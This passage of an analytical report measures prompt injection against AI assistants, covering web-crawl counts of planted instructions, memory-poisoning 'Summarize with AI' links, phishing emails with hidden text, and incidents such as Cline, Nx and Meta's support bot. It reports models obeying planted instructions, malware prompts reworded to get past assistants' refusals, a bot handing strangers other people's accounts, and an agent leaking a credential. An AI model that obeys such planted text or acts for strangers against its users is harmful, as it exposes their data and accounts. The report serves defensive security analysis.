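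Vendors also have a commercial reason to interrupt users less, as Anthropic did with the "Act without asking" setting in its browser extension. Meta describes an internal coding agent whose developers want as little human intervention as possible. Meta's solution is to filter the agent's data by author, which is reasonable inside a company but impossible for an assistant that has to read mail from strangers.

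Published accounts give more information about which limits exist than about how many people use them. Google manages Workspace's rules centrally, so customers don't each have to write their own. OpenAI lets users and administrators decide whether to turn on Lockdown Mode, and its announcement doesn't include how many have done so. Counting the products that offer a restricted mode is therefore a poor way to estimate how many assistants run in one.

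### When nothing goes wrong

Rehberger argues that organisations will gradually abandon the limits they do have. In the passages Willison quotes from Rehberger's essay on the normalization of deviance, he says that vendors let a model's output trigger important actions even though it is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence it. Nothing bad happens most of the time, so they relax their precautions or skip human oversight entirely, reasoning that "it worked last time".

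A rough calculation supports him. If one session in a million encounters an attack, as assumed earlier, a company that runs a million sessions should expect about one attack. Even if its assistant obeyed half of all planted instructions, the company would have about a 61% chance of having no compromises. A million sessions without a compromise are therefore almost no evidence that the assistant is safe.

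One reply is that ordinary software also went through a careless period, which ended when defaults improved, as happened with SQL injection. Better defaults protect even people who never think about security policies. Meta hopes for something similar with MCP. If every tool declared which of the three risky properties it involves, an application could automatically allow an action, block it or ask for approval.

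This reply is plausible in the long run, but parameterised queries protected databases while letting a shop's website keep all its features, whereas CaMeL's policies made it fail almost half of the banking tasks it could otherwise complete. The better database defaults also came after a decade of breaches, so attacks on assistants could be routine for years before the industry fixes them in the same way.

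Default settings will probably become safer first for assistants with one narrow job. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to send any, so its developer can remove that ability with almost no loss of usefulness. An assistant that reads mail, browses the web and pays bills loses far more usefulness with every restriction, and attackers also have the most to gain from hijacking it.

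## How many planted instructions have been found

An assistant with weak defences is at risk only if someone plants an instruction in something the assistant reads. The public web is the easiest place to look for these attempts, because anyone can download large parts of it and search the text. Researchers know much less about attempts in email, company databases and other private services.

### The largest count

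Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of billions of pages each month, and got through about half of its October 2025 edition. The search had three steps:

1. They collected wordings from earlier research and from reports of real attacks, then swapped in synonyms (such as "commands" for "instructions") to get 3,963 phrases.
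2. They looked for these phrases in every page and in the technical data that a web server sends along with it. This gave 27,860 matches.
3. Two reviewers discarded matches that only discussed prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles. They judged similar matches in groups and the doubtful ones individually.

This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). That is about 8 pages per million and one host in 87,000. The review had removed more than half of the raw matches.

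The researchers also ran the phrases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger total is useful for studying what people plant, but it can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only the results that matched.

The instructions cluster heavily on particular websites. In the Common Crawl data, each affected host had an average of 34 affected pages. In the combined data, one version of a request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts. A page count can therefore jump when a single website changes its layout.

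Website operators wrote 81% of the planted instructions in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% came from people posting on someone else's platform, for example to advertise a job. Less than 2% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users. Comments are the closest thing on the web to the email Ana received, because a stranger has inserted the instructions into something the reader wanted to read. The researchers found comments with planted instructions on 127 pages, or about one page in 9 million.

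### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this text or reuse this profile |
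| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or cite this page as the authority |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or a secret |

Only four of the 13 theft attempts target secrets such as passwords. The other nine target the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The disruption category includes 157 instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Counting these and all 13 theft attempts, at most 170 instructions could do serious damage, or 1.1% of the total. Even if all 170 came from Common Crawl, they would affect only about one page in 8 million.

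Most of the others are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their content. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but an owner who feeds random numbers to an unwelcome scraper would probably consider it self-defence. Many of the protective instructions don't count as attempts under the definition used here, because they only tell AI systems to leave the content alone.

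About half of the 15,387 instructions are in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display. The researchers accepted every match in a header as real because they saw no ordinary reason for such phrases to be there. An assistant that receives only the text of a page doesn't receive the headers, so many of these instructions can't reach the assistants that most people use.

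The headers also suggest that few independent authors wrote the instructions. An identically worded instruction to repeat a fixed string forever appears on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM carries an instruction on 1,017 hosts. These are probably the same hosts, in which case one operator or one piece of software could account for half the hosts in the combined data.

### What happens when a model reads them

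To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 with different wordings and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand.

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
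| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models that received plain text did worst, following 8% of the instructions, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that its author had hidden a sentence. White text on a white background looks like any other text once the colours are gone, whereas the HTML still shows how it was hidden.

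The failures occurred when the longer forms exceeded some models' input limits. These failures explain little of the difference, since excluding them raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. However, small models failed most often and are also the most likely to follow planted instructions, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

Models that companies keep private, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed out the attack in a quarter of the trials. In six cases across all the models, a model warned about the instruction but obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

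These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose automated search broke most defences. This is partly because the texts here are much cruder, and nobody had adapted them to a particular model. The trials also involved no tools, so they can't show whether an agent would go on to delete a file or send an email. Each wording counted once, whether it came from one page or a thousand, so the average doesn't describe what an assistant would typically encounter.

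Still, the count allows a rough check on the earlier assumption that one session in a million encounters an attack. Suppose an assistant reads ten random web pages per session. If one page in 8 million carries an instruction that could do serious damage, about 1.25 sessions in a million would encounter one. Real assistants don't pick pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found fewer instructions on the 10,000 most popular websites than on obscure ones. So for web pages alone, the assumption looks too high, if anything, unless the search missed many instructions.

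### How long they stay

The researchers then looked up older copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained a planted instruction. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 65.8% for those from a year earlier. So most of these instructions date from 2024 or before, when few people had an assistant that could browse the web and act on what it read.

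The sample includes only pages that had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out every page that had one in 2024 and then lost it. The figures therefore don't show growth of about half in a year. Such losses seem to be common. When the researchers rechecked the instructions in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs, in January 2026, about a third had gone, often because a job advertisement had expired or the owner had changed a form.

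Attackers benefit when planted text stays in place for a long time, because it takes no further work. An instruction that fails against this year's assistants may still be there when someone connects a weaker one, or when an assistant gains a tool that makes the instruction dangerous.

### A rise of 32%, but from what?

The forecast is about growth, and the best evidence of growth comes from Google. Its researchers searched Common Crawl editions from different months, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. They first looked for popular phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fit the subject of the page, and checked the results by hand. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by the 32% mentioned earlier.

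If that pace continued for a year, the number would triple. But Google gives no absolute count. A 32% increase could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33, which chance could easily produce, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be too large for chance. Even the larger rise could come from one big website if Google counted pages, as the two hosts with 1,463 pages between them show. Google doesn't say whether it counted pages or websites, or whether it adjusted for the changing size of the archive. Two points in time also can't show whether the rise was part of a trend.

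Most of the instructions Google found were harmless or self-interested. Some authors jokingly told AI systems to change their tone, and others asked them to add useful context to a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors, in at least one case using text apparently written by an automated marketing tool. One site tried to direct AI systems to a page that never stops loading.

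The malicious category covers theft and destruction. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gives is a website author's experiment. Security researchers published effective methods for this in 2025, but Google did not see attackers using them in significant numbers. Some pages contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thinks are unlikely to work.

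Google nevertheless expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication. It argues that assistants are better targets now that they can carry out harmful actions more reliably, and that attacks take less effort because attackers are using agents to automate their work. Both reasons are plausible, but they repeat the argument for the forecast and add no independent evidence. Google's warning is a little more credible because the company sells assistants and so has little to gain by exaggerating the danger.

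### What security companies found

Security companies have published individual cases instead of rates. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes 13 cases. The most elaborate is a scam page advertising military glasses. It contains 24 hidden attempts to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. The page's author repeated the instruction in several languages, encoded it, split it into pieces and made some copies appear only after the page had loaded.

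This is the best evidence of effort in any of these searches. The author had a clear way to make money from the attack and knew what kind of system would read the page. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in actual use.

The other 12 cases are varied. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, donate money or subscribe to a paid plan. One promoted a site that impersonates a betting platform, and another contained an instruction to produce the word "cabbage" five million times.

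Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of everything Unit 42 detected, compared with about 1% for harmful commands in Khodayari and colleagues' data. The two teams looked in different places and may have counted differently. Unit 42 also gives no total, so its 14.2% could be a handful of pages or thousands.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten sites found by the security company Forcepoint, which published the list on 22 April 2026. One site, which contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

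Several of the ten look less sinister than their descriptions. One that Sewani classes as an attempt to steal an API key may well be part of a puzzle, because it also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking contests. Another is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suspects that the label is a disguise in case someone inspects the code, but a joke is the simpler explanation. A third is a request for a poem about corn, and a fourth is an instruction to insert the word "cows" repeatedly, much like the line in Arvind Narayanan's biography in 2023.

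Sewani argues that identical wordings on different sites suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition, with 54 wordings accounting for 95% of all instructions, but concluded that their data does not show coordination. People copying a famous phrase from a blog post would produce the same repetition.

### Companies that want to be remembered

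The most convincing evidence that planting instructions is a regular practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different instructions from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

The technique uses a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on a company's website, or a similar link in an email. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks what to buy.

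The instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, as in Varonis's August attack on Copilot, so a defence that treats only web pages and tool results as untrusted won't stop it. But the user has to click the button, and can see the whole address by hovering over it.

The companies didn't need any skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET, which provides the button ready-made. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get a website into the memory of AI systems. The practice is about as mild as an attempt can be, but it fits the test for routine attempts better than anything in the web crawls, because dozens of unrelated companies used the same cheap method and new examples appeared within two months.

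Microsoft reports that the effect of the planted instructions depended on the assistant and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. Microsoft counted distinct instructions rather than clicks, so the number of people whose assistants now favour one of these companies could be tiny or very large.

### A phishing email with two readers

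Criminals have started to combine planted instructions with ordinary phishing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the email security vendor Barracuda described on 7 October 2026.

The email looked like internal correspondence. The sender and recipient had the same address, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation. For the human reader, the email included a password-protected attachment and its password. Security software often can't scan such attachments, and opening this one would lead to stolen credentials or malware.

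The email also contained a hidden instruction for the recipient's assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary and lead them back to it. The attacker doesn't need the assistant to have any tools, because the recipient carries out the remaining steps.

According to Mascellino, Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no case in which an assistant followed the instruction. The campaign is therefore good evidence that at least one phishing group thought the hidden text worth adding, but it doesn't show how much the text helped. Adding it takes almost no effort, so it is worth including even if only one recipient in a hundred uses an assistant that obeys. The email still works as ordinary phishing on everyone else.

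Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false urgent task to the summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire the money to the attacker.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

In December 2026 a developer found instructions to his AI agent in error messages, which no search of web pages or email would have covered. The agent was running ordinary queries through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. After about an hour some of the queries failed, and the error messages contained a long English text addressed to the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

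The text contained a request for the agent to send back details that the queries didn't require. These were the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools.

To check whether someone had tampered with the connection, the developer repeated the requests with a separate program, which confirmed that the answers came from Alibaba Cloud's own servers. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. The checks were sensible, but he ran them on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

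Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that the messages were its own. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and it promised to stop sending such information as prompts. The Hacker News points out that the developer also got the text after a single request, which the company's explanation doesn't account for. He sent none of the data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

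This was an attempt by the definitions used here, even if the motive was good, because a company tried to make a customer's agent hand over information without asking the customer. The text was also better placed to influence an agent than almost any page in Common Crawl, because it came from a service the developer had chosen, in reply to a question from his agent. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts to steal data in more than a billion pages, but a large cloud provider could show the same request to every agent that its abuse rules flag.

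### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded politely, written in Polish or placed in an image. It also misses attacks that contain no instruction, such as the forged punctuation described earlier. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. The method affects Google's conclusion about sophistication too, because such a search will find mostly crude attacks whether or not more sophisticated ones exist.

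A website that recognises AI agents can also show them a page with a planted instruction. If it shows everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page, no archive of the web would contain the attack.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything that requires a login. More importantly, it contains no email, shared documents, calendar invitations, support tickets or private code, which are where assistants have the most access and where an attacker can choose the victim. For example, Khodayari and colleagues' data include 48 instructions that promote a job candidate, but applicants send most résumés directly to employers, so the true number could be thousands of times higher without changing that count.

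Email and assistant providers could fill much of this gap because they can search what their own systems process, as Microsoft did on a small scale with 60 days of links. Two measurements would help the forecast far more than another list of alarming pages: a monthly rate of planted instructions per million emails, measured the same way each time, and a repeat of Khodayari and colleagues' search on a later edition of Common Crawl. The original search took about four weeks.

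### How the numbers grow in the retelling

Security companies earn more when customers worry about attacks. Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes, and Sewani's article ends by assuring Forcepoint's customers that they are protected. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an earlier article on how attackers poison AI tools, includes a pitch for the company's email protection. This incentive doesn't make the findings false, and anyone can look at the websites that Unit 42 and Forcepoint name. But security companies decide which cases to publish and what to call them, and they have no reason to report a month in which they found nothing.

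Later accounts also tend to describe the findings in stronger terms. Sewani's article presents no evidence that any agent obeyed one of the ten pages, yet Forcepoint later called them "working attacks" in promotional material. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, summarized the Google and Forcepoint findings by writing that the attack is "being executed against production AI systems". Google had reported texts on web pages, most of them harmless, and had not observed how any assistant responded to them.

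Even organisations with nothing to sell can publish a wrong number. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50. Microsoft had counted 31 companies and 50 instructions. An AI system wrote the summary and seems to have confused the two figures.

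## Attacks that reached real victims

The searches for planted instructions found thousands of attempts but no confirmed loss. Attackers have harmed people and companies through AI assistants, but mostly without using planted instructions. In the incident with the most victims, the attacker stole an assistant's access tokens and didn't need to trick a model.

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift held an access token for each connection.

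In August 2025 an attacker obtained these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, dates them from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google thinks these credentials were the main goal. Support cases can contain passwords because people sometimes paste them into requests for technical help.

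Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The losses probably varied a lot, because some companies' support cases may have contained working cloud keys, while others may have contained only names and phone numbers.

At first the theft seemed limited to Salesforce data. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

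CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* accurately linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. But Google describes no manipulation of Drift's model, and a scheduling app with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker. The thefts still count as exploitation under this report's definition, because an outsider used an assistant's access against the companies that used it.

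### Coding assistants turned against their owners

A month earlier, an attacker had tampered with Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

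The malicious code added to Amazon's Q extension for VS Code started the Q assistant and asked it to produce commands that would wipe the computer and the owner's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Ordinary malware would have contained those commands itself. The code reached customers, but a syntax error prevented it from running, and AWS says nothing changed in any customer's environment.

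CyberInsider reports that the attacker claimed to have wanted to expose "AI security theater". That would explain why someone would deliberately write code that didn't work, but an attacker whose code had failed by accident would also have a good reason to make this claim. Either way, the attempt reached real users but didn't compromise any of their assistants.

The next attack, on Nx, did work. Nx is a tool for building software projects, with 4.6 million downloads a week according to the security site HackerNoob.tips. GCVE's *MAL-2025-41439* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, includes the Nx team's account of the attack.

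On 21 August 2025 the Nx team added an automatic check on the titles of proposed code changes. The check pasted each title into a command, so a stranger could put their own command in a title and the system would run it, the same kind of mistake as SQL injection. Someone pointed this out on X that evening, and the team removed the check the next day, but it remained in outdated branches of the project. On 24 August an attacker used one of those branches to steal the token used to publish Nx.

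Two days later the attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the service that distributes it. npm removed most of them about four hours after the first appeared. When someone installed one, it collected credentials from the computer and posted them to a repository, likely a public one, under the victim's GitHub account. Some victims had no projects that used Nx, but they had an editor extension that fetched the latest version just to check its number, so opening the editor was enough to trigger the attack.

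The malware also used the victims' AI coding tools. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* names Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. The malware prompted them to search the computer for settings files and other plain text, and to save a list of the locations. The prompt told them not to include the files' contents, which probably made the request look more innocent. StepSecurity calls the attack the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants in a supply-chain attack.

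The assistants were not very dependable for the attacker. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* found at least four versions of the prompt in successive releases. Okta thinks the attacker changed the prompt to get past refusals, obtain a fuller list of sensitive files and speed up the search.

The assistants probably added little to the damage, because the malware already had the victim's permissions and could have searched for files without help. A model may recognise an unusual file name that a fixed list of search terms would miss, so the assistants could have led the attacker to a few more credentials. Socket reports thousands of stolen credentials and HackerNoob.tips reports over 2,349, but neither figure shows how many a model helped to find.

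By the definitions used here, any assistant that produced the list was compromised, and the thefts clearly did harm. But the malware prompted the assistants directly, much as their owners would, and they did not come across the attacker's text in an email or on a web page.

### A bug report with instructions for a bot

Prompt injection most clearly played a causal role in the attack on Cline, another coding assistant. The attack began with a bug report on Cline's GitHub page, where the company had Claude sort the reports that strangers file. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, describes how an attacker could get from a bug report to the token used to publish Cline. Steps 1, 5 and 6 below are documented, while steps 2 to 4 are the likely route.

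1. On 21 December 2025 Cline set up the bot. Claude read each new bug report and could run commands on a temporary machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report.
2. The attacker files a report whose title contains an instruction, worded as a routine step that Claude has to complete before it can continue. Claude runs the command, which downloads and starts the attacker's code.
3. The temporary machine has no permission to change Cline's source code. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share stored files, and the attacker's code replaces some of those files with altered ones.
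4. Another job, which publishes a new version of Cline every night, loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs where Cline keeps its publishing tokens, and the attacker copies one.
5. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, made the weakness public on 9 February 2026. He had reported it to Cline on 1 January, but the company did nothing until he published. It then removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. For npm it deleted the wrong one, and the page it used to check the result showed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked.
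6. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

Accounts of the attack differ on how certain steps 2 to 4 are. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the bot but doesn't say this attacker did it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, says the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker used the flaw Khan had disclosed.

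*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives the most specific account. It attributes the attack with high confidence to an unknown person who found Khan's public test code before Khan published his findings. Rizwan also credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly job, which an attacker using this route would reach. The attacker therefore very probably got in through prompt injection, though the public evidence does not prove it.

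According to the same account, the attacker "probably" released the altered version as a proof of concept. If so, the best example of a harmful prompt injection may have been a stunt. It still counts as an attack because the attacker had no permission and strangers ended up with software they had not asked for.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a blog post that reported about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since automated systems often download a package many times. Cline says that nobody accessed any user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software that poses no security risk. The blog post describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access. These descriptions can both be right, but people who don't know they have OpenClaw can't manage it. Plate (2026), writing for a software security firm, rated the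 overall impact as low.

The impact could easily have been much worse, because someone with the same token could have published malware like that used in the Nx attack. Both attacks probably began with a title that a stranger typed on GitHub. In the Nx attack, an ordinary program ran the title as a command, while in the Cline attack, a model seems to have followed it as an instruction. Cline says any replacement for the bot will have read-only access.

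The attack also shows how a sandbox can fail. The bot ran on a temporary machine with few permissions, which should have contained the damage, but files could pass from that machine to a more privileged one.

### Asking for somebody else's account

In June 2026 Willison described a much simpler attack. Hackers asked Meta's AI support bot to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. The bot did so, which let them take over some high-profile accounts. Willison had trouble believing the story until several sources verified it.

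According to Willison, Meta had connected the bot to a system that could take a user through the entire account recovery process. The hackers relied on that access and needed no stolen token or software of their own. The confirmed loss is control of an unspecified number of accounts.

Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, and he has a point. If Meta had told the bot to help people change their email address, the bot was following its developer's instructions and failed to check who was asking. The bot was still exploited by the definition used here, because outsiders got it to act against the account holders it was meant to help. A more injection-resistant model might not have prevented this, but an ordinary rule requiring confirmation from the old email address would have.

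Help desk workers also fall for callers who pretend to be someone else. But a caller has to reach and persuade an employee, and the next employee may be more careful. Hackers who find a request that works on a bot can repeat it until the company notices.

### Add-ons and the software around models

OpenClaw reached Cline's users without their consent, but many people install it deliberately. By the end of January 2026, two months after it appeared, it had over 114,000 stars (roughly equivalent to likes) on GitHub. It connects to messaging services, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills.

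Attackers soon began publishing malicious skills. The certification company AI CERTs reports that Cisco observed prompt injection traffic from newly installed skills on 9 February. Between 17 and 19 February, the security firm Hudson Rock recorded malware stealing agents' tokens from an infected computer. This theft is better evidence of a real victim than a count of malicious skills, because it's possible that nobody installed a given skill. The counts also vary because security companies use different criteria and search over different periods.

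Attackers have also gone after the software that connects assistants to models. In March 2026, a supply-chain campaign targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models. The campaign also compromised the security scanners Trivy and KICS and the communications service Telnyx, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, so the attackers were not looking only for AI products.

On the day of the LiteLLM attack, Willison pointed out a related weakness in Claude Code's automatic safety check. By default, the check let the agent install any package a project already listed. If an attacker tampered with one of those packages, the agent could install it without asking anyone.

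Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks on two flaws that together let a stranger run code on a LiteLLM server. Wiz also recorded attackers sending prompts to AI applications to try to make an agent run a command. The attackers couldn't see the agent's answer, so they looked for indirect signs that the command had run. Wiz collected these attacks with decoy systems, so they show what attackers try but involved no real victims.

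In July 2026 a ransomware attack called Jadepuffer destroyed a trained model. According to Acuris' *Protecting the AI Supply Chain From a Growing Wave of Attacks*, the attackers got in through software widely used to develop and operate AI systems. The attack was on a company's AI development software rather than on an assistant.

### Keys planted in two million prompts

Dragos, an industrial security company, ran an experiment from July to November 2026 that is harder to classify. It sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing bait that existed nowhere else, such as a web address or a working key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Anyone who used the bait must therefore have seen that prompt.

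Dragos found that data from at least three AI providers had leaked, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 keys in the second half of October, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. They tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with the stolen keys. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that the thieves looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models and created their own user accounts so they could get back in.

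The prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models by passing their requests to other companies. OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems, and it removed three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three, although those companies have each published a disclosure.

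The three companies gave different explanations. Phala said an attacker had compromised one of its servers. Novita had mistakenly sent some customers' requests to MiniMax, the Chinese company that made the model, so no break-in was necessary. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which a third party then used to download stored prompts. By that account, the agent exposed the credential by mistake, without anyone tricking it.

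Someone who steals prompts from a hosting company only copies text, so the theft is not in itself an attack on an assistant. It fits the definition if the prompts contain a key that the assistant uses for its work, because the thief can then use the assistant's access, much like the attacker who took Drift's tokens. A coding agent may well include such keys in its prompts when it reads a settings file.

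Dragos's decoy keys opened only empty accounts, so stealing them harmed nobody. But the providers also handled real customers' requests, and thieves almost certainly copied those too. The thefts therefore very likely harmed real customers, though the experiment could not identify or count them.

### What the assistants added

The table groups these incidents by the attacker's way in.

| Way in | Incident | Did a model follow the attacker's text? | What the assistant or AI service added | Confirmed loss |
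|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens | Drift, August 2025 | No sign of it | Access to customers' Salesforce data and some mailboxes | Data and credentials, from up to 700 or more organisations |
| Tampered software | Amazon Q, July 2025 | No, the code failed | Would have deleted files and cloud resources | None reported by customers |
| Tampered software | Nx, August 2025 | Yes, after the break-in | Listed files for the malware | Thousands of credentials |
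| Tampered software | LiteLLM, March 2026 | No sign of it | A central point for requests to models | A compromised release |
| Malicious add-ons and malware | OpenClaw, February 2026 | Unclear | Tokens for connected services | Some agents' tokens |
| Instructions in a bug report | Cline, February 2026 | Very probably | Ability to run commands | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads |
| Request to a support bot | Meta, by June 2026 | Yes | Ability to change an account's email address | Control of some Instagram accounts |
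| Flaw in AI development software | Jadepuffer, July 2026 | No sign of it | No assistant involved | A trained model |
| Theft from model hosts | Dragos's experiment, July to November 2026 | No | Keys contained in prompts | Bait keys, and probably real customers' prompts |

Only the Cline and Meta attackers seem to have got in because a model followed their written instructions. In the Nx attack, the attacker used models after breaking in. The other attacks were mostly credential thefts or ordinary attacks on software. The largest would have succeeded even if Drift's model had been immune to prompt injection.

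The incidents therefore support the premise about access more strongly than the one about planted instructions. Drift's tokens were valuable because hundreds of companies had connected their data to one product. Tokens that expired sooner or gave access to less data would have limited the damage.

Both attacks that relied on manipulating a model became public in 2026, and both targeted bots that could act on a stranger's request without a person's approval. None of the 2025 incidents in the table began with text planted for an assistant to find, which fits the sceptics' predictions for that year. Two cases are far too few to establish a trend, but they are what we would expect if companies are giving bots more power to act.

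Neither attack was the disaster Willison had predicted for coding agents. In May 2026, three months after the attack on Cline, he wrote that "we still haven't seen" it.

### Why the totals are unreliable

A list of famous incidents can't show how common such attacks are, and the available totals are only slightly more informative. In IBM's 2025 study of data breach costs, 13% of responding organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, according to Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*. The most common cause was a compromised application, plug-in or programming interface, which fits the pattern in the table. Of the organisations with such a breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

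The 13% covers far more than exploited assistants. A company would presumably have answered yes if it had lost data through Drift, but also if a thief had copied its trained model. The figure also can't be applied to companies in general if IBM mainly surveyed companies that had already suffered a breach, as a study of breach costs might well do.

Incident databases have other problems. The AI Incident Database treats the attack on Cline as one incident with five reports, so anyone counting reports would count the attack five times. It lists Cline as both a deployer of the system and a harmed party, and it describes the parties' roles as alleged, which is a careful way to record a disputed case. But the database depends on published reports, so a theft that never reaches the press is unlikely to appear in it.

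The US government keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is useful for deciding what to fix first. It includes only flaws with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw. The tampered Amazon Q release has a CVE number, although it did no damage. The Drift attacker used valid tokens, and Google found no underlying flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A list organised by flaw could therefore include a failed attack but omit a theft from hundreds of companies. It also has only one entry per flaw, however many victims the flaw led to.

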